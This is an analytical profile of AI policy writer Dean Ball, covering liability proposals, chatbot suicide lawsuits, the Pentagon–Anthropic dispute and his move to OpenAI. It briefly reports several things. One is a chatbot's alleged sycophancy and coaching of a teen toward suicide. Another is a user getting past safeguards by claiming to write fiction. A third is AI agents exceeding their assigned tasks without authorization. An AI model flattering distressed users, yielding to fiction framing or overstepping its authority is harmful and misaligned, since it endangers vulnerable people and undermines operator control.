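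By July 2025 the appropriations committee had shelved the bill for the time being, according to The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private governance of AI. Ball was a fellow there. He disclosed in the newsletter version of his proposal that it reflected some of his work for Fathom, but said he had not drafted, edited or reviewed any bill. He was also a Fathom fellow after his White House job, according to his Big Think author profile, *Dean Ball*. Fathom's support for the proposal is therefore not independent.

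### Objections to the scheme

A safe harbor gives developers less reason to look for dangers that the standards do not cover. One reader of Hyperdimensional argued that companies need an incentive based on outcomes as well as procedures, because no set of rules will cover every risk. Ball made the opposing argument that under tort law, a developer that discovers an unlikely but terrible danger may do better to keep quiet, so that it can later tell a court nobody could have foreseen it. Both effects are plausible, so a safe harbor could make developers less likely to hide the dangers they find but also less likely to look for them.

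Ball suggested ways to limit the protection. One was to hold companies liable for harms serious enough that they lose their certificates. Another was to apply the full safe harbor only to smaller harms, such as those below $500 million. For larger harms, a court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Plaintiffs in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, so this presumption might add little to developers' existing protection. Ball acknowledged that some developers might not bother to join if the presumption replaced the safe harbor entirely.

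The private bodies might also go easy on the companies they certify. Developers can choose among them and will be tempted to pick the most lenient, much as issuers of risky mortgage securities found agencies willing to give those securities high ratings before 2008. Ball relies on the collective penalty to discourage this, since a developer that joins a lax body risks losing its protection because of another member's misconduct. He told a reader that revoking a license would be very expensive for a state, so a state would do it only in response to serious harm.

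But the severity of that penalty also makes the threat less believable. A commission has a strong reason to decide that a certifier was not negligent if the alternative is to strip protection from half the industry, including companies that did nothing wrong. The law could instead require each certifier to post a large bond and forfeit it after a serious failure, which would punish the certifier without exposing its other clients.

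A reader who works in mortgage finance offered a partial precedent. Since 2010, American law has protected lenders from certain claims if their loans meet basic requirements. The reader thought this had helped, but warned that bad loans can take years to fail and that some of the bodies overseeing lenders have long been short of staff. AI certifiers could have the same problems, and AI changes faster than mortgage lending.

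The AI policy researcher Anton Leicht liked Ball's general vision but argued in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that it has a foundational problem, because developers will opt in only if they fear ordinary liability. Making tort law fairer would weaken their incentive to seek certification, so the scheme gives lawmakers a reason to leave it harsh. Ball had described tort litigation as a casino. Leicht replied that the scheme depends on litigation staying that way, and that companies in other new industries would still be exposed to it.

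Leicht also doubted that liability would restrain a company that believed it was about to change the world. Such a company could opt out and release its system anyway, and a private body would have no authority to stop it. This is a good reason for government to keep some power to act before a release, no matter who certifies ordinary products.

### The change of heart

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI for negligence and product liability. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and coached him toward his death, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also asked the court to order changes such as age verification and parental controls.

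Two days later, Ball called the case "the tort system working as designed" in Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*. He cautioned that the complaint gave only one side and that Raine had got around the model's safeguards by claiming to be writing fiction. He took no position on whether OpenAI could reasonably have prevented the death, but he said his criticisms of tort law were not aimed at cases like this.

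Ball's main reason was that everyone had predicted the danger so poorly. A central issue in the case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and go along with them. He pointed out that the EU's AI Act, Colorado's AI law, SB 1047 and the pending SB 53 do not mention it. Researchers had better ways of testing whether a model could help build a bioweapon than of deciding how it should treat a troubled teenager, and he said his own writing had the same gap. Courts deal with harms that have already happened, so they do not have to predict them. He compared this to OpenAI's practice of releasing models gradually so that society can learn from experience.

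He also argued that American judges had often adapted liability law to new technology in ways that helped innovation. He wrote in an essay for Big Think that before the Industrial Revolution, a merchant could sometimes sue a competitor for setting up in the same area, and landowners could sue neighbors who built anything that did not fit the "natural" use of the land. This history shows that the common law can change a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that the law can change fast enough for AI.

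The argument about prediction also undermines the proposal Ball made that spring. Private certifiers would have drawn on the same experts who overlooked sycophancy, so their standards would probably not have covered it either. If OpenAI had held a certificate under the newsletter's version of the proposal, the Raines would have had to prove something worse than carelessness. Under the paper's version, OpenAI could have argued that their son had misused the product.

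Ball still thought tort law could crush the American AI industry if left unchecked. He wanted legislation to guide judges, and technical standards for how models should treat children and people in distress. In October he wrote in Hyperdimensional that existing common law was likely to work well "for the next few years, and perhaps much longer", though it might eventually need profound changes.

One reader of the August post objected that tort suits were also the first response to car accidents, and that they worked so poorly for everyday claims that insurance and heavy regulation largely took over. That history is compatible with relying on the courts for a few years, but it counts against relying on them for much longer.

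### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, who has written with Ball on regulating AI companies instead of models, makes a more systematic case for the courts in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ramakrishnan argues that negligence suits general-purpose models better than strict liability does, because it is flexible enough to cover their many uses and takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people.

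He would also make negligence claims easier to bring. Developers would owe a duty to avoid economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. If a model did something close to a crime or an intentional tort, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless. Both changes would help the retiree if the model had defrauded her on its own, but they would help her less if the fraudster was the developer's customer.

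Ramakrishnan shares Ball's worry that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He concludes that lawsuits are not enough, and that government or neutral outside experts urgently need the power to make sure developers look for risks and reduce them. Ball's October statute requires developers to publish their methods but gives no one that power.

Ball's draft statute makes only a short addition to liability law. Under it, a court hearing a common-law claim over AI "should consider" the distribution mode and whether anyone had material control. The distribution mode is whether the developer published the model's parameters, hosted the model on its own servers or put it on users' devices. A person or company has material control only with both the practical ability and the legal authority to direct or change the system in the specific context where the harm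 occurred.

A company that hosts a chatbot will usually have material control, because it can monitor conversations and change the model. The developer of an open-weight model usually will not once someone else is running it. In the retiree's case, the clause would help an open developer more than a hosted service. But it creates no defense, sets no presumption either way, and leaves the burden of proof unchanged. A judge could reasonably answer that the open developer chose to give up control. The clause is far less than the unified framework Ball had called for in August.

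### The chatbot lawsuits

Courts have given some early support to the view that existing law can reach AI companies. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of a family's claims against Character.AI go ahead in an earlier case over a teenager's suicide. The judge also rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, Bloomberg Government reported. The ruling means the family could win if it proved its allegations, but the judge did not decide whether the company was careless or caused the death. It therefore leaves open whether judges and juries can work out sensible standards of care for AI, the question that matters most to Ball's theory. Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026 that courts had started to hear the first major batch of suits over AI models.

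OpenAI is the defendant in many of these lawsuits. Fortune (2025) reported seven suits that November alleging that ChatGPT had driven users to suicide or harmful delusions, including some with no history of mental illness. After the Raines sued, the company published a statement on where its systems "can fall short" and promised to keep improving them, according to Tech Policy Press.

Ball changed his mind almost a year before he took a job at OpenAI, and his new view favored the people suing the company, so the job cannot easily explain the change. It does give him a stake in whatever he writes about liability from now on.

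## The White House, the Anthropic dispute, OpenAI and the newsletter's reception

Before OpenAI, Ball worked for another institution he has written about, the White House. He was at its Office of Science and Technology Policy from mid-April to 11 August 2025. His Hoover Institution biography calls him the "primary staff drafter" of *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July.

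### The AI Action Plan

A staff drafter has a lot of say over a plan's wording but much less over its aims. President Trump had ordered the plan in January, before Ball arrived. Three senior officials signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, who ran Ball's office; David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The plan's three pillars cover faster innovation, infrastructure such as data centers and power supply, and international diplomacy and security.

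Some provisions closely match Ball's earlier writing. The plan would require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Ball had argued in 2024 for regulating that kind of physical bottleneck instead of AI models. The plan also encourages open-weight models, which he had defended against SB 1047, and lets developers decide whether to release them.

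The provision on state laws fits his principles less well. It would steer federal AI funding away from states with "burdensome" AI regulations but leave states free to pass prudent ones. Its goal is much the same as that of the preemption statute Ball proposed that October, but its method is looser because officials would decide case by case which laws were burdensome. Ball complained seven months later that American governance had become "more and more informal and ad hoc".

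Under the plan, the government would also buy language models only from developers that keep them objective and free of "top-down ideological bias". Trump signed an order on preventing "woke AI" in federal agencies the same day. The order lets vendors meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's specification, which resembles the transparency rules Ball favors. But Ball's newsletter is based on the belief that the state does not know what "beneficial" AI means, and officials will have similar trouble defining "objective".

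The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog that tracks corporate influence on government, names Ball as the main architect of two other orders from that day. One speeds up federal permits for data centers, and the other promotes exports of American AI. The group does not credit him with the order on woke AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who had supported SB 1047, titled his review of the plan "America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good". A coalition of labor, consumer and environmental groups answered with a "People's AI Action Plan", arguing that industry lobbyists should not write the rules. The Revolving Door Project objected to the plan's deregulation, its pressure on state laws and its instruction to drop climate change and diversity from federal guidance on AI risk.

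### "Clawed" and the Anthropic dispute

While Ball was in government, the administration expanded a contract that let the military use Anthropic's model, Claude, in classified work. The contract, first negotiated under President Biden, prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which find and kill targets without human involvement.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, drawing on a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. Hegseth then threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that restricts the use of a company's products in military contracting. He also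 said he would stop all military contractors from having "any commercial relations" with Anthropic.

Ball responded on 2 March in *Clawed*, where he disclosed that he had worked in the administration when it expanded the deal, but not on the deal itself. He conceded much to the Pentagon. Military contracts often limit how a product may be used, but usually for technical reasons, as when a manufacturer certifies a fighter jet only for certain conditions. Anthropic's terms seemed to him more like policy, and he thought that companies probably should not set such terms and the military probably should not accept them. In his view, a country that wants limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons should pass a law.

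But two administrations had accepted the terms, and no law forbade them. Ball argued that the rational response was to cancel the contract and publicly explain why. The Pentagon also worried that it might receive Claude inside another contractor's product, with Anthropic's restrictions still attached. Ball thought it could address this by issuing guidance to contractors or adding a new procurement clause barring such restrictions in classified work. Anthropic would then have lost only its classified business.

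Ball considered the designation an attack on private property. He saw "no difference in principle" between Hegseth's action and the military asking Google for everyone's search records and threatening to designate the company if it refused. The government would pay for what it took, but the owner could not set terms or refuse to sell. Ball also considered the designation an attack on speech, because the government was punishing Anthropic for holding different ideas and acting on them in deciding how to sell its product.

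The Google comparison is a strong argument against the boycott Hegseth threatened, which Ball called "corporate murder", because Anthropic depends on chips and cloud computing from companies that also sell to the military. It is weaker against a designation limited to military contracts, which would let Anthropic keep its terms and sell to everyone else. Ball answered that even the narrowest designation treats an American company like a foreign adversary for turning down a deal.

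The essay is also an elegy. Ball opens with his father's death and compares the dispute to the "death rattle" of the American republic, whose decline he thinks began long before Trump. He urges readers not to assume that democratic control of AI means government control, and he applauds AI companies for caring about the two restrictions.

Pentagon officials objected to any private company limiting lawful military operations, whether or not they planned to do what Anthropic had ruled out. They feared that Anthropic might withdraw Claude in the middle of an operation. Trump and Hegseth also accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Ball's alternatives did not fully address the Pentagon's concern, because a new procurement clause would not by itself have removed Claude from systems already in use. However, the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove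 Claude and, by Ball's account, had used the model in military strikes the weekend before he wrote, both of which are hard to reconcile with an urgent danger.

Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, the day after "Clawed" appeared. Anthropic sued. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said the suit would not change the decision, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal* (2026).

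Two courts have since disagreed. Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and in August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation made under one of them. Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order against commercial relations.

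On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

Anthropic has asked the Washington court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, and Axios expected the government to appeal the San Francisco ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). So far, Ball's free-speech argument has won in one court and lost in another. His statement that the designation power is "reserved exclusively" for companies under foreign adversaries' control now looks wrong as a description of the law, though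 the Pentagon had never before used the power on an American company.

Ball also predicted that the dispute would make capital more expensive for the whole AI industry, and he posted that he could not recommend investing in American AI to anyone. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business because of the designation, but one company's loss does not show that capital became more expensive for the others.

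### OpenAI and the quarrel over open weights

Ball announced his move to OpenAI on 18 June 2026. He told Axios, in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), that the frontier lab was a new kind of institution and he wanted to help shape it. The new Strategic Futures team works on legislative proposals and on OpenAI's internal governance. It reports to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who said the company and Ball "won't always agree on everything".

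Ball started on 6 July. Eleven days later he posted a long comment on X about Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes much of it. Ball thought Kimi K3 roughly matched the best public models of early 2026 at coding. He was surprised that China allowed its release, but added that he himself "might be fine" with open models at that level of risk.

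Ball's economic argument was more contentious. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because free competition deters companies from investing in AI infrastructure. He thought this would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public good, which he considered dystopian.

He then predicted that Washington would warn that Chinese models might contain backdoors. It would not need to ban them, because the warning would create enough regulatory risk to scare off every regulated company. This extended a point he had made in "Clawed", that companies with government business already avoided the Chinese developer DeepSeek for fear of regulators.

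Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, read the post as lobbying. He wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Ball had called regulatory risk the administration's "best strategy", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, in which an industry uses regulation for its own benefit. Michael, the Pentagon official from the Anthropic dispute, called Ball the "supreme village idiot" of AI. He also argued that government agencies had blocked Chinese AI on their employees' devices through a "democratic process" and not "some Deep State scheme".

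Ball replied that he did not endorse such a strategy, which he called "ill-justified soft-law discouragement". That is consistent with "Clawed", where he attacked vague regulatory threats against Anthropic. But "best strategy" was a poor choice of words for a prediction he disliked, especially when the strategy would help his employer.

His view of open models had changed more than his policy. In 2024 he had attacked SB 1047 largely because he thought it would outlaw new open models, and he later said he had entered the field partly to defend them as a check on concentrated power. By July 2026 he thought they could also concentrate power in the hands of the state. The claim that investment would dry up is weak, because companies that sell chips and cloud computing gain when models are cheap and widely used, and so have a reason to pay for open models.

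Several such companies soon took the other side in public. Microsoft organized a 24 July open letter in favor of open weights, and 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, interpreted it as an attempt to prevent a government ban. OpenAI added its name later.

### Concentrated power and "The Silent Consensus"

Ball set out a fuller view of power in August, when he launched the Strategic Futures team's blog. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), he argued that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and police willing to serve and workers willing to pay taxes. If machines can do the fighting and administration, and data centers can supply the revenue, a government may no longer need the public's consent, and people could lose their power while still voting in regular elections.

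His remedy is a balance of power rather than maximum decentralization. He considers power badly balanced if any malicious person can easily harm millions, or if one company or a small group of companies controls the economy. He also cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks without their operators' authorization. This helps explain why he no longer saw open models as a sufficient answer.

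Some of the team's principles are in tension, as Ball admits. He wants people to be able to use AI anonymously in many settings. He also wants every high-stakes AI action that affects a bystander's safety or property to be traceable to a responsible person or organization. Both are reasonable, but the post does not explain how a system could trace those actions without exposing anonymous users.

Ball's November essay, "The Silent Consensus", argues against the belief that machines are bound to replace both people and institutions. If they were, there would be little point in this project of designing a balance of power between the two. The essay is more an argument for trying to design one than a forecast.

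### Readers and influence

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, gave Ball an early platform by publishing Ball's April 2024 email about SB 1047 on the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen also leads the Mercatus Center, where Ball later became a fellow.

People who worry about catastrophic risk have mostly treated Ball as an opponent worth arguing with. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours pressed him at length on whether rules would come too late. Mowshowitz disagreed with Ball about SB 1047 but sided with him over Anthropic. In *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz quoted Ball's warning against describing the formal designation as the government "backing down". In *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI*, Mowshowitz listed mistakes people make about the limits of superintelligence and specified that Ball did not make them.

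Conservatives are divided. Ball has held posts at several right-leaning think tanks, including the Heritage Foundation. In *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation wrote that few people had shaped AI policy as directly as he had. But Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’* reported that most of Trump's supporters applauded the move against Anthropic, and described Ball as a believer in an older conservatism of limited government. Gizmodo also found it odd that someone who had worked for Trump still expected the president to act on principle.

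The Revolving Door Project lists Ball among its "AI villains". Its profile covers his think-tank posts, his part in the Action Plan and his opposition to SB 1047, but leaves out his support for SB 53 and his break with the administration over Anthropic. It therefore describes his affiliations more fully than his views.

The best evidence that Ball has influenced policy is his work inside government, on the Action Plan and the two executive orders. The evidence from legislation is weaker. California shelved SB 813, the bill based on private governance. The FRONTIER Act shares wording with his draft statute, but that does not show that its sponsors took it from him.

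Much of the remaining evidence shows that people paid attention to Ball. The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026) credited "a single tweet" from him with setting off that July's debate over open models. "Clawed" got several times as many likes as his earlier posts and led to an interview in The Atlantic, but the Pentagon went ahead the next day.

### The question of independence

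Dellinger made the conflict-of-interest objection bluntly, writing that Ball's real problem with open models seemed to be the "dent" they put in OpenAI's profits. The Revolving Door Project makes a broader version of this objection. OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, and one of its main goals is preemption of state AI laws, a policy Ball has repeatedly supported. The Next Web's *OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect and Google’s transformer pioneer* (2026) described Ball's hiring as part of the company's preparations to go public.

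Ball proposed preemption nine months before he joined OpenAI, so he did not get that opinion from the job. This only partly answers the objection, because a company can hire people whose views already suit it and give them a larger audience.

Ball has usually disclosed his interests, including his fellowship at Fathom and his stake in an insurance startup. His posts on OpenAI's blog carry a notice that they reflect only his own views. Readers therefore know whose views they are reading, but they can't know what he has decided not to write. An essay opposing OpenAI on something that would cost it money would be a better test of his independence. "The Silent Consensus" criticizes a belief common in the industry, but OpenAI loses little by publishing it.

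The open-weights post is the hardest case to judge. Ball wrote it less than two weeks into the job, and its economic argument favored his employer over cheaper rivals. But he had told Wiblin in September 2025 that open models might turn out to be terrible, and OpenAI later signed the letter defending them.
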